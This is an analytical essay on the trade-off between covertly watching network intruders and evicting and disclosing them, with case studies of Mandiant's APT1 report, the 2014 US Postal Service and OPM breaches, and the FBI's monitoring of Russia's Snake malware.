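In *On Disclosure of Intrusion Events in a Cyberwar*, a vulnerability broker (a dealer in undisclosed software flaws) who writes as thegruq gives the counterintelligence case for keeping quiet about intrusions. An adversary that does not know which of its operations have been detected cannot correct its mistakes, and its commanders will trust their own capabilities less. Defenders can also use a known intrusion to feed the adversary false documents, as Stoll did with his decoy files, or to hack the hackers. On this view, announcing an intrusion that could still yield intelligence wastes a scarce resource.

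The argument suits an intelligence agency better than a newspaper. An agency can feed an adversary lies for years, whereas the Times wanted the intruders gone. Once the Times had expelled them, they knew they had lost that network. After that, staying silent could hide only how the defenders had found them and what else Mandiant knew. The broker also concedes that any one secret is worth less because there are so many intrusions, and that political considerations sometimes justify disclosure.

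Mandiant had far more to lose by publishing. Visi Stark, the lead author of its later report, described Mandiant's secret "hops program" in Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*. When Chinese hackers were using a small company's server as a hop point for attacking others, Mandiant would offer the company a new server if it left the hacked one running under surveillance. The analysts watched terabytes of stolen files pass through, and often had the passwords to open them. Stark acknowledged an awkward question about liability when such a server was used to attack somebody else, a question that had also troubled Stoll.

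Stark's team came to think that watching the hackers and cleaning up after them one victim at a time achieved too little, so it proposed exposing the most prolific group. Mandiant's executives refused, but changed their minds after hearing a rumour that the US government was about to publish details of the same infrastructure. If the hackers were going to abandon the relays anyway, Mandiant would lose much less by publishing first.

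### What the APT1 report changed

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) appeared on 18 February, less than three weeks after the Times article. It described a different group from the one that had hacked the newspaper. Mandiant identified APT1 as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai, and counted 141 victims since 2006. In the 91 cases it could measure, the group had kept its access for an average of 356 days. Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for detecting the group, including internet addresses, domain names and file signatures. Mandiant's larger customers already had these, so keeping them secret had mostly hurt everyone else.

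In the report, Mandiant admitted that publication would sharply shorten the life of some indicators and make APT1 harder to follow. Within a day, on 19 February, the group's operators abandoned domains, altered registration records, removed tools and planted new back doors, according to Essner. An organisation hoping to block APT1 by its published addresses therefore had very little time. Worse, a victim that had not yet found the intruders might now face new back doors that the report did not list.

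Old indicators can still reveal old break-ins, though. A company that had kept its network records could search them for addresses the group had used in previous years, even after the group changed servers in February 2013. Because intrusions lasted nearly a year on average, this was probably the report's main benefit to other victims, but no one seems to have counted how many found APT1 that way.

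The group slowed down but did not stop. Mandiant's experts told a US congressional commission that activity had fallen for about a month, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News (2013). Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* reported that by May the group was working at 60 to 70 percent of its earlier level and had broken into some of its former victims again. Mandiant later estimated that the group returned to consistent activity nearly 160 days after exposure, according to The Hacker News (2014). These estimates are compatible if activity dropped sharply and then recovered slowly. But an outside firm, Cyber Squared, saw little change in the group's operations by late April, according to SecurityWeek.

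According to the same Mandiant figures, APT12 took about 150 days after the Times article to return to its earlier level of activity. Much of that pause may have been a response to the APT1 report, which came out only 19 days after the article. Essner states that the Times coverage did not stop intrusions but the APT1 report did, and that all the suspected Chinese groups reacted to the report together.

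Whether the report had a lasting effect is disputed. The congressional commission's draft found no sign that exposure had changed China's attitude to commercial espionage, and concluded that Unit 61398 had merely made its future intrusions harder to detect and attribute. Executives at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said attackers targeting the company stopped immediately, according to SecurityWeek's *Lockheed Martin Says Attackers Went Quiet After Mandiant’s APT1 Report*. But attacks also appear to stop when an intruder switches to tools the defender cannot recognise. Stark believes the army broke up most of the group and moved its people and tools to other units, and that Chinese hackers became somewhat more cautious. He had an obvious interest in the report's success, but admits that its effect is debatable. Snake, a Russian espionage program, also survived repeated public exposure.

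Publication gave defenders about five months of reduced activity from one large group, but Mandiant lost many of its surveillance points. The trade was reasonable for Mandiant, which expected to lose those points anyway. An agency that could watch the adversary's servers undetected might reasonably have decided against publishing.

The choice between publishing and watching was also less stark than either side suggested, because a publisher can release enough for other victims to search their networks and still keep some means of following the intruder. Essner notes that the hackers changed only what Mandiant had disclosed, not the indicators it had held back. Mandiant showed the NSA and the FBI its report about two days before release, and they asked it to omit one indicator connected with continuing work. This suggests that publication did the agencies little harm, although two days is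 not long to check 3,000 indicators against every open investigation.

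## The US Postal Service, 2014: two months of silence at the FBI's urging

The US Postal Service took its instructions from investigators, unlike the New York Times, which decided for itself when to evict its intruders and when to publish. An intruder had copied the names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers of about 800,000 current and former postal employees. Social Security numbers are hard to change, and a thief can use one to borrow money in its owner's name.

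Sixty days passed between the first warning, on 11 September 2014, and the public announcement on 10 November. *Statement of Randy S. Miskanic* (2014), written testimony to Congress by the Postal Service vice-president who ran the response, gives a dated account of those days. The first instruction to keep quiet came from the Postal Service's own inspector general, a watchdog office that also has criminal investigators. The FBI also urged silence, five weeks into the investigation.

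### From four servers to a hundred machines

On 11 September the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), which helped federal agencies deal with intrusions, told the inspector general's office that four Postal Service servers were sending unauthorised communications to the outside. Over the next few days the office warned the Postal Service's head of information security and told him to take no action, including investigating further, scanning the network, rebuilding machines, resetting passwords, taking systems offline or looking up internet addresses. The stated reason was that uncoordinated steps would probably make the Postal Service less secure. Six years later, the Five Eyes agencies gave similar warnings about early password resets and careless look-ups.

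The instruction stopped the security staff from acting alone, but the investigation went ahead. From 16 September the inspector general's agents met daily with the security team and with postal inspectors, who are the agency's police. They copied the contents of the suspect servers and installed monitoring devices. On 19 September the chief information officer told the postmaster general that only the two investigative bodies should act against the threat, because premature action could endanger the network further. By 2 October the investigators had installed better tools and found three compromised user accounts and 29 more servers.

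On 7 October they learned that a large file had left the network. They could not read it because the intruder had encrypted it, and they kept watching partly to find out what it contained and where it had gone. By 16 October they suspected that it held employees' personal data, but told the postmaster general that they needed much more forensic work to be sure.

In its classified briefing the next day, the FBI warned that cleaning up the network, or telling employees or the public about the breach, could lead the intruder to strengthen its hold. US-CERT repeated the advice on 23 October. Its director also cautioned that the Postal Service was moving very aggressively, and that an under-resourced plan could alert the intruder and make eviction harder.

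Between 26 and 28 October, the investigators reconstructed employee data from a compromised server and confirmed that the intruder had accessed it. They did not confirm until 4 November that the data had left the network. US-CERT sent its recommendations for removing the intruder a day later. Over the weekend of 8 and 9 November, the Postal Service restricted traffic between its network and the internet, removed compromised machines and accounts, and tightened administrators' logins. It told its employees and the public about the breach on Monday 10 November.

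Watching the intruder did help the agency evict it. Miskanic told the hearing that the intruder had entered about 100 of the agency's more than 225,000 servers and workstations (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Examining Data Security at the United States Postal Service*, 2015). If the agency had cleaned only the four servers in the first warning, it would have left most of the intruder's access in place, as The Times would have if it had cleaned only three computers. It is unknown whether the government also learned anything useful about the intruder, which Miskanic refused to identify because the matter was classified.

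### Fear of the intruder and lack of preparation

Miskanic defended the delay on counterintelligence grounds, saying that an intruder who learned of the coming eviction might hide deeper in the network or sabotage it. When the subcommittee's chairman, Blake Farenthold, said he would unplug a home computer that behaved strangely, Miskanic replied that an alerted intruder could have harmed the agency's ability to deliver the mail.

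The first danger was real, because this intruder encrypted and renamed stolen files and deleted the traces, and would probably have hidden better after a clumsy eviction. The evidence for sabotage is much weaker. Miskanic described no destructive tool and no attempt to reach the mail-sorting machines, though the FBI may have had grounds that it could not make public. The intruder also looked like a spy, with little reason to wreck the network. Officials told reporters that the intruder did not seem interested in identity theft or card fraud. The Press Herald named Chinese government hackers as the suspects, though the officials declined to comment on who was responsible.

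Miskanic also gave reasons unrelated to how the intruder might react. For weeks the agency did not know what the file contained, so it could not tell employees who was affected or answer their questions. It also wanted credit monitoring, a service that alerts people when somebody borrows in their name, to be ready before 800,000 people asked for it. In other breaches, victims had tried to use such services before they were open.

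These are reasons to prepare an announcement quickly, and they justify only a short delay. The agency did much of the preparation in secret by having its departments plan, from 23 October, for a "hypothetical" theft of employee data, without confirming that one had happened. As a result, the announcement came one day after the eviction weekend. If the planning had started when investigators first suspected a theft of personal data, the agency would have had about another week to prepare.

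Some of the delay probably came from a lack of preparation, which nobody mentioned to employees. In InformationWeek's *USPS Played Cat And Mouse With Cyber Attacker*, John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggested that the Postal Service either lacked the processes and controls for a fast response or depended on contractors who could not start immediately.

The inspector general's later audits support him. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Service Mass Data Compromise Response Plan* (2015) found that the security office lacked the forensic services and specialised equipment to work out how far an intruder had got. The investigators therefore spent nearly two weeks of the watch installing tools that a better-prepared agency would already have had. The office also left two of the response plan's six sections unused because, a manager told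 the auditors, the plan was not designed for outside intruders. Senior management disputed this.

An agency that cannot yet evict intruders has a practical reason to wait, and it can easily present that reason as a counterintelligence one, which matters when judging any request for silence. Both reasons were present in this case, and Miskanic's account does not show how many days of delay each caused.

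### Would earlier action have saved the file?

The loss of the file came to light 26 days into the investigation. The intruder may have stolen it while investigators were watching, but neither Miskanic's written timeline nor his answers at the hearing establish when the intruder took it.

The evidence on when the theft happened is mixed. Just before the discovery, investigators had seen suspicious remote communications from several compromised machines, so the intruder was probably active during the watch. But the intruder also reached a backup of customer inquiries whose records stopped at 16 August, almost four weeks before the warning. That would fit a theft in August, although somebody could equally have stolen an old backup in October.

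A different response to the warning could have saved the employee file only if the intruder took it on or after 11 September. Even then, unplugging the four servers would probably not have been enough. Miskanic told the hearing that none of them held the employee data, which the intruder had reached by a different route, and at that point nobody knew about the other machines.

Restricting the whole network's internet connection in September might have worked. When the agency did this in November, retail counters, the public website and mail delivery carried on as normal, but staff lost remote access and could not exchange email with anyone outside. That disruption is tolerable for a weekend. In September, however, the agency would not have known where the intruder had access, and it might have had to reconnect with most of the back doors still open.

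The Postal Service could also have protected the data while leaving the intruder connected. It kept its most critical records on separate systems, but Miskanic explained that a reporting process had exposed this file. A quiet search for stray copies of Social Security numbers, or a limit on large outgoing transfers, might have prevented the file's theft. Either step carried some risk of alerting the intruder, and the first instruction ruled out even scanning. Miskanic's timeline includes no such measure before the eviction.

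Jasper Graham, the former NSA official, assured Sternstein that agencies which watch an intruder are "by no means going to put sensitive data at risk". He was speaking generally and had no inside knowledge of the case. At the Postal Service, the investigators could not have given that assurance for at least the first month, because they did not know which machines the intruder controlled or what was on them.

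### Employees who could not protect themselves

At the hearing on 19 November, Representative Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, objected that the agency had decided when to tell its employees about the theft based on its own interests. Somebody who knows that a thief has their Social Security number can watch their bank and credit card accounts. "But if I don't have that information, I am defenseless," he said. Lynch wanted agencies to notify employees as soon as they know of a breach of a file containing Social Security numbers, and he threatened legislation to force them to.

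He also argued that such a theft would happen again if the Postal Service suffered nothing for it. Unlike customers, who can leave a company that loses their data, postal workers could hardly withdraw their records from their employer.

Miskanic replied that on 11 September the agency knew only of suspicious activity on four machines. By mid-October it had fragments of a deleted file, but "we didn't know if it was one or 800,000 at the time". The agency also needed to finish evicting the intruder before the intruder heard about it. The U.S. Postal Service's *USPS Cyber Intrusion and Employee Data Compromise* (2014), a set of questions and answers for employees, gave only this last reason and assured them that nobody knew of any misuse.

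Miskanic was right that the Postal Service could not have warned employees in September, because nobody had yet discovered the theft. The two months in the headlines therefore overstate the delay that Lynch could fairly complain of. Under Lynch's own rule, employees would have heard on 16 October, when investigators suspected that the file held their data, or on 28 October at the latest, when they confirmed that the intruder had reached it, so the dispute is over a delay of 13 to 25 days.

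Not knowing the full contents was a weak excuse for silence during that period. The agency could have told employees that a theft was possible and that details would follow. It did this with a second group of records. On 10 November it mentioned a possible compromise of injury compensation claims affecting "a small number of employees". By December the number was up to 485,000 people, with claims going back as far as 1980, according to FCW's *USPS breach wider than first reported* (2015). Some of these records included medical details and bank routing information, according to the National Postal Mail Handlers Union's *Union Notified of New Developments in USPS Data Breach* (2014). In the U.S. Postal Service's *Cyber Intrusion Update*, the head of human resources admitted that the agency could neither confirm nor rule out that this file had left the network, but the agency still wrote to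 the people concerned.

The episode also partly supports the agency, because its first estimate was badly wrong and many claimants may have ignored the early notice. But a follow-up letter corrected the mistake, and the early notice helped those who took it seriously.

The agency's better argument is that warning employees might have tipped off the hackers. At Berkeley, Stoll's staff could telephone one system manager at a time without alerting the intruder, but nobody can warn 800,000 people in confidence. Any good reason to hide the coming eviction was therefore also a reason to delay the warning, so employees' protection depended on how fast the agency could evict the hackers. The eviction came three weeks after the FBI's briefing. That may be reasonable for a network of this size, but Miskanic never explained why the agency could not have done it in two weeks.

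The agency could meanwhile have given employees some protection without mentioning a theft. Much of its advice to them on 10 November was to check their account statements, order their free annual credit reports, and report anything odd. As at The Times, a routine reminder to do these things would probably have alerted nobody, although fewer people act on a reminder than on news that somebody has stolen their records.

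The silence probably did employees little harm, judging by what is known. In a second set of questions and answers, for customers (U.S. Postal Service, 18 December 2014), the agency still knew of no malicious use of the data, and no later case seems to have come to light. Social Security numbers also stay useful to thieves for decades, so a few weeks' delay covers only a small part of the period in which employees are exposed. But the lack of known misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a victim of fraud can rarely tell which of many breaches the thief's information came from, and a spy's use of personnel records would not show up on a bank statement. James Lewis, a cyber-policy expert quoted in the Press Herald, thought that China was collecting large sets of data on government employees for counterintelligence and recruitment, which would also fit the theft that year from the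 Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Credit monitoring does not protect employees against that. The agency also could not have known in October that the outcome would be favourable.

### Who knew before the employees

The Postal Service did tell some people outside the investigation. It briefed White House officials on 20 October. On 22 October it gave classified briefings to staff of the House and Senate oversight committees about the planned eviction and the suspected theft of employee data, and it briefed them again on 7 November. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the full House committee, defended the agency, saying it had told the committee why it stayed silent, while none of the companies breached that year had come forward voluntarily.

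Early briefing of this kind is a useful check because it makes the agency explain its reasons to outsiders while they can still object. It also makes a later cover-up harder. Nine days after the announcement, Miskanic had to defend the dates in public and under oath.

Briefing Congress was only a partial check. The first briefing came 41 days after the warning and two weeks after the discovery that the file had gone. It was classified, so the staff who heard it could not consult the employees. Nobody at the hearing said that the staff had questioned the delay or asked for a deadline. Even Lynch, whose subcommittee oversaw the postal workforce, said that he had learned of the theft from the newspapers on 10 November. For 19 days, congressional staff knew of the suspected theft while the people affected did not, and nobody who was briefed had the job of representing them.

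The unions were the obvious candidates to give an employee's view during the silence. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) alleged that it heard of the breach one day before the announcement, according to the National Law Review. It filed a labour complaint on 10 November. The complaint also covered the agency's refusal to bargain over a suitable timeline for notifying employees, according to Winston & Strawn's *USPS Settles Post-Breach Unfair Labor Relations Practices* (2015). A May 2015 settlement, which APWU (2015) called precedent-setting, gave the four postal unions the right to bargain over the effects of the breach and to get answers to information requests within seven days. The terms that the union published include no deadline for telling employees about a future theft. An agency that wanted an employee's view before then could give one or two union officials security clearances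 in advance and brief them alongside Congress.

Secrecy also shut out some of the agency's own responders. *U.S. Postal Service Cybersecurity Functions*, a July 2015 audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that several of the contacts named in the response plan lacked the clearance for classified information about an intrusion. The December audit found that by September 2015, only 16 of 28 key staff had clearances. The July audit also found no round-the-clock team to analyse incidents and no procedure for incidents reported by outside organisations, as this one was. FedScoop's *USPS refutes OIG report on ‘ineffective’ cybersecurity* reported that the Postal Service called the July findings out of date.

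Neither audit assessed whether the silence was justified. The July audit expressly excluded the response, and the December audit covered only the response plan and how the agency had used it. The inspector general would have been poorly placed to judge the silence anyway, because the same office had given the instruction to take no action and had helped run the investigation.

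## The Office of Personnel Management, 2014: the second intruder nobody was watching

Six months before the Postal Service kept quiet about its intruder, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had also left one in its network, for a clearer purpose. OPM is the US government's human resources department, and in 2014 it also ran most of the government's background investigations, the checks on people who apply for sensitive jobs or access to secrets. OPM watched the intruder for almost ten weeks and expelled him when he came close to the investigation files. A second intruder, whom nobody had noticed, then copied those files.

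The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff wrote the fullest public account, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), after a year's investigation. They called the two intruders X1 and X2, though either may have been a team.

### The watch and the "Big Bang"

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, a federal cybersecurity team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training paper from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, traces the warning to an unnamed third party. CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* attributes it to Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system. In both accounts the alarm came from outside OPM, although Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* dates the first traces of intruders to July 2012.

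OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder and gather counterintelligence. According to *Cyber sand table series* (Rick Howard, 2022), a reconstruction by a former head of the US Army's computer emergency team, OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, approved the plan within five days. The investigators believed that the intruder could reach only one part of the network, and that this part held no personnel data. The FBI and the NSA helped follow him while OPM prepared to evict him.

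The intruder took manuals that described OPM's systems and their most important users. It seems more likely that he took them before the watch began. Howard dates the theft to November 2013, and Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, said that the attackers already had the manuals when the warning came (Dark Reading, 2016). ODNI places the theft during the watch, which would mean that the decision to watch him let him take them.

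The watch ended when the intruder began loading keyloggers, which record what someone types, onto the workstations of several database administrators. With their passwords, he might soon have opened the background files. On 27 May, OPM and the Department of Homeland Security evicted him in an operation they called the "Big Bang". They reset the administrators' accounts, gave new accounts to users whose old ones he had compromised, and took the affected machines offline.

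Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, explained the timing to the committee's investigators. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," he said, and the danger now was "having them in too long". His judgment about that intruder is hard to fault. An eviction in March would probably have missed some of his footholds, while a longer wait would have put the files within his reach. The agency also had a plan ready and recognised the event that should trigger it, but Wagner was weighing only the risks from an intruder it could see.

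### Eleven months unseen

On 7 May, while OPM was watching the first intruder, the second logged in with the credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for the agency, and installed malicious software and a back door. Because the account was genuine, the login looked like a contractor starting work.

FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) published an official timeline of what followed. With later details from Krebs on Security (2016) and Howard, it gives this sequence:

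| Date | The second intruder | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | Logs in and plants a back door | Is watching the first intruder |
| 27 May 2014 | Keeps his access | Expels the first intruder |
| 3 July to August 2014 | Copies the background investigation files | Says publicly that it lost no personal data |
| 15 December 2014 | Copies 4.2 million personnel records | Installs a tool that decrypts network traffic that month |
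| 26 March 2015 | Copies fingerprints | Has still not found him |
| 15 April 2015 | Is still connected | Notices an unknown encryption certificate |

It is not quite certain when the second intruder got in. Chaffetz said that both intruders had established themselves by the beginning of 2014, but the committee's staff conceded that OPM's poor records left the details of entry unclear.

OPM's own staff eventually found the second intruder, according to a letter for the House Oversight Committee (2016) by Elijah Cummings, its senior Democrat. Recently installed equipment revealed the unknown certificate, and Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, then found two servers sending signals to an outside computer. The malicious program was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use. The agency believed it had evicted the intruder by 24 April. A former Homeland Security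 official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, and that it is easier to be sure the malicious software is gone than to be sure the people who planted it are.

### Records that expose spies

The background files covered about 21.5 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015), 19.7 million of them had applied for a background investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The files recorded debts, drug use, mental health treatment, relatives and contacts abroad. The intruder also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

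A foreign intelligence service can use stolen background-check records to find spies who aren't in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers were missing from OPM's files even when they worked in an embassy under State Department cover. Anyone with the stolen files could compare them with a list of embassy staff and look closely at the people who didn't appear in them. Krebs on Security, citing the Washington Post, reports that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing mainly for this reason.

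Fingerprints create a similar danger because they stay the same when an officer travels under a new name, so a match could reveal the officer's true identity. The files also help an intelligence service choose whom to recruit or blackmail, since they record the money troubles and private embarrassments of people with access to secrets. Because applicants must name their foreign contacts, a government could also search the files for its own citizens who know American officials and investigate them as possible informants.

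Resetting passwords cannot undo this kind of loss. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off". The intruders might also have altered or invented records, for example to give one of their recruits a security clearance, though the Congressional Research Service knew of no evidence that they had.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. China dismissed the speculation as neither "responsible nor scientific". The United States treats spying of this kind as a matter for counterintelligence rather than the courts, and the Congressional Research Service thought criminal charges unlikely. Collecting evidence for a trial was therefore a weak reason to watch the intruder. Watching could be justified only by what investigators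 learned about him and how well it helped them prepare to evict him. Anything they learned remains secret, but it would have to be remarkable to match what the intruder learned from the files.

### Did the watch cause the loss?

Distraction by the first intruder can explain only a small part of why OPM missed the second. CBS News gave this explanation, and it may be true of the 20 days when both were inside. But the second intruder went unnoticed for another 323 days after the first was gone. The first had also gone unnoticed until outsiders alerted OPM, when the agency was not watching any other intruder.

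A subtler version of the argument is that the Big Bang made the agency overconfident. On 21 July 2014, while the second intruder was stealing the background files, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told ABC that "there was no information that was lost", as Howard recounts. People who believe they have cleaned a network will probably search it less thoroughly. Still, the agency kept working on its security. In June 2014, it began a trial of a detection product from the security company Cylance and awarded a contract to rebuild its computer systems.

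Poor visibility explains much more. OPM began logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only in March 2014. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the new monitoring helped, but not enough to catch the malicious software that arrived in May. When OPM finally installed Cylance's stronger product in April 2015, the product found about 2,000 malicious or unwanted programs, though most had nothing to do with this intrusion.

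Howard, whose own records were among those stolen, calls the decision to watch "a huge blunder" for a team with almost no security tools, and argues that an immediate reaction might have saved the files. He is right that the team was badly equipped, but an immediate eviction would probably not have changed the outcome. If the second intruder arrived on 7 May, he was not yet there to expel in March, and a contractor's stolen password would still have let him in later. Resetting that password might not have helped for long, because Howard dates the intruders' presence in KeyPoint's network to December 2013.

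Some plan might still have worked, because some protections do not require the defender to see the intruder. Chaffetz thought OPM should have secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug" to protect the clearance database. At a June 2015 hearing, printed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2017), he also asked why the agency kept forms on the network for people it was no longer investigating. Moving those old files offline would have protected millions of people from both intruders. Disconnecting the whole database would have protected everyone in it, but it would also have halted investigations that other agencies needed.

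The committee's staff stressed two-factor login, which requires more than a password, above any other protection. At the time, 99 percent of OPM's users could log in with only a password, although federal rules had long required an identity card as well. If OPM had required the cards, a password stolen from KeyPoint would have been useless, or at least much less useful.

The second intruder logged in on 7 May, 48 days after the first warning to OPM, and began copying the background files 105 days after that warning. Requiring a card to log in by 7 May might have kept him out, but a later requirement would have been weaker because he already had a back door. According to the committee's staff, OPM adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, and he still took the fingerprints that March.

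The staff's headline finding is that the breach "was preventable", but in the passages that Krebs on Security and Nextgov quote, they say that better controls could have delayed, reduced or potentially prevented the theft. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because an intruder who controls a contractor's computer can sometimes wait for the contractor to log in with a card and then use the open connection.

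Even so, the best explanation is that the agency lacked basic controls, which made the files easy to steal, and had poor visibility into its systems, which let the theft go unnoticed. The agency had chosen to spend little on either. According to House Oversight Committee figures, its cybersecurity budget for 2015 was $7 million, the lowest of the 24 agencies listed, and only $2 million of that was for preventing intrusions. The committee's staff called the result "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology".

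The decision to watch contributed to the loss only if it delayed these protections. It could have, since people trying not to alarm an intruder tend to postpone visible changes. But introducing identity cards would have given the intruder little reason to suspect he had been found, because the agency was already years late in meeting a government-wide rule that required them.

### Saying nothing after the eviction

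The committee's staff also criticised OPM for not announcing the 2014 breach. The agency had good reason for secrecy while it planned the Big Bang, but that reason ended on 27 May. On 10 June, Seymour testified to a Senate subcommittee about the agency's technology plans and, Howard writes, did not mention the intrusion. The public learned of it from the New York Times on 9 July. OPM then confirmed the break-in but stressed that it had lost no personal information, which it believed to be true.

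An earlier announcement might not have saved the files. The second intruder had been copying them for six days when the newspaper's article appeared, and he continued into August. Employees also could have done little with a warning in June, before he took their records. The silence mainly deprived Congress and other agencies of a reason to demand better protection while there was still time. A private warning to OPM's contractors could have been more useful than a public one, because the first intruder had, according to Nextgov, taken some contractors' names and partial Social Security numbers.

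The agency's reassurances may also have done some harm. If the second intruder followed the news, he learned that OPM was talking only about the other break-in.

The committee's staff accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage and making false statements to Congress. They also rejected OPM's claim that the two breaches were unrelated. They attributed the first to a group called Axiom and the second to one called Deep Panda, both of which security companies link to China. They judged the breaches "likely connected and possibly coordinated". The two groups had the same target, similar methods and similar timing. This is reasonable evidence that they had a common employer, but it does not show that one gave the stolen manuals to the other.

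Beth Cobert, who had replaced Archuleta, replied for the agency in *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM* (Cobert, 2016). She disagreed with many aspects of the committee staff's work and wrote that it did not fully reflect the agency's current state, pointing to two-factor login, new security managers and better monitoring. Her reply was about OPM in 2016 and did not discuss the decision to watch in 2014. Her list of improvements in effect supported the committee's view of what had been missing.

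The Democrats' objections were more relevant to the cause. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Cummings said that nobody, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the attackers until OPM caught them with advanced tools it had deployed itself. He thought the Republicans had treated Seymour unfairly and had neglected the weak security rules for contractors such as KeyPoint. His claim about detection is too broad, because outsiders did detect the first intruder. It is a fair defence of how OPM's staff handled the second, but it also makes the original plan look worse. If even the intelligence agencies could not see who was in the network, OPM had little basis for believing that it was watching the only intruder.

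### What a watcher has to assume

A gain-loss judgment is complete only if the defender can see every intruder and every foothold. No defender can be sure of that, so defenders have to judge how reassured to be when they see no other intruder.

How much a defender can learn from weeks with no sign of a second intruder depends on how good the monitoring is. If the chance of a second intruder is *p*, and the monitoring would detect one with probability *d*, then the chance that one is present despite not being detected is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When *p* is 50 percent, monitoring that catches nine intruders in ten lowers the estimate to about 9 percent. If it catches only one in ten, the estimate barely falls, to about 47 percent.

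OPM was much closer to the second position. It had learned of its first intruder from outsiders, which was good evidence that its own monitoring missed intruders. A victim that learns of a break-in this way should assume there may be others and improve its monitoring before relying on watching an intruder for a long time.

The danger is greater if the intruders work for the same service, because after one is evicted, the service can check which of its other routes still work. After the Big Bang, the second intruder's employer could have concluded that OPM had not found him. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is another reason to keep searching after an eviction.

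OPM's signal for ending the watch also covered only the intruder it was following. The agency acted when that intruder came close to the background files. The second intruder reached the mainframe that held them on about 23 June, according to Dark Reading, and no alarm sounded. Stoll's alarms on the decoy files in Berkeley would go off no matter who opened them. A similar alarm on unusually large transfers from OPM's database would have given the agency a chance to catch an intruder it did not know about.

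## Snake and Cozy Bear: watching Russian services for years

OPM could watch an intruder only inside its own network, where it missed another one. Two allied services watched Russian hackers from better positions. From about 2015 until 2023, the FBI monitored hacked American computers that a Russian spying network used to relay stolen files. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, reportedly broke into the office network of a Russian hacking group in Moscow.

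The FBI was tracking Snake, a malicious program that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) began developing in late 2003. Security researchers call the FSB unit that ran it Turla. The fullest public account is the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, in which FBI agent Taylor Forry asked a federal judge on 4 May 2023 for permission to disable Snake on eight American computers. Forry was arguing for a warrant and did not include everything the FBI knew.

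### How the FSB used American computers

The FSB put Snake on hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. Some belonged to the people it wanted to spy on, but most were hop points that only relayed traffic. A file stolen from a European ministry could therefore travel through an American company's server on its way to Russia. If the ministry's defenders checked their outgoing connections, they would see an ordinary American address.

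On each infected machine, Snake inserted itself into the core of the operating system and checked the first packet of data in every incoming connection. If the packet contained that machine's secret authentication code, Snake took over the connection. Otherwise it passed the data to the intended program. An infected web server therefore kept serving web pages, and security products that looked for traffic in unusual places found none.

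Each copy of Snake also kept a configuration file, which its developers called the Queue. It held encryption keys, authentication codes and the addresses of usually four, and at most ten, other infected machines. Anyone who could read the file on one machine knew where to look for the others.

### Owners who let the FBI watch

In 2016 the FBI found an address in one of these files that belonged to an organisation in San Jose, California. The FBI told the owner that its computers were probably infected, got permission to scan them and found Snake. It then asked to leave the program running and monitor it, and the owner agreed. Traffic from San Jose led the FBI to other machines, whose owners it approached in the same way. Forry describes seven owners as examples:

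| Owner | How the FBI found the machine | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| A, San Jose | Address in a Queue file, 2016 | Allowed monitoring |
| B, Syracuse | Traffic with A, 2018 | Allowed monitoring |
| C, a cloud customer in Oregon | Traffic with B, January 2020 | Allowed monitoring |
| D, South Carolina | Traffic with A and B, 2018–2022 | Allowed monitoring |
| E, Los Angeles area | Evidence from 2017, then traffic with D, 2021–2022 | Allowed a scan but refused monitoring |
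| F, New York state | Traffic with A, 2020–2021 | Had closed and thrown the computer away |
| G, a cloud customer in Maryland | Traffic with A, early 2022 | Refused to cooperate |

The FBI treated these owners better than the Postal Service treated its employees, because the owners knew about the intruder and could refuse, as two of them did. Owner F is the exception. The FBI contacted this owner only in 2022, at least several months after seeing the traffic, and Forry gives no reason for the wait.

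The owners still took a risk. Snake recorded keystrokes even on hop points, so the FSB could steal the passwords of anyone who used the machine, and Forry does not describe any protection for those users. An owner could consent to the monitoring of its own computers, but not on behalf of the people whose files passed through them, and it probably could not identify those people.

### Reading the traffic and building PERSEUS

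To read Snake's messages, the FBI needed to understand a custom protocol, obtain a key from the Queue file and calculate a random number that changed with each session. It got the key from infected machines. Mistakes by the FSB helped with much of the rest, according to CISA's *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware*, a joint advisory that the Five Eyes agencies published in May 2023.

The most serious mistake was in the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret over an open line. Both use the same prime number *p* and base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ mod *p* (the remainder after dividing gᵃ by *p*), while the other picks *b* and sends gᵇ mod *p*. Both can then calculate the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod *p*. An eavesdropper has to work back from gᵃ mod *p* to *a*, which is impractical if *p* is large enough. Today *p* is normally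 at least 2,048 bits long. Snake's developers used 128 bits, which is short enough for an intelligence agency to break.

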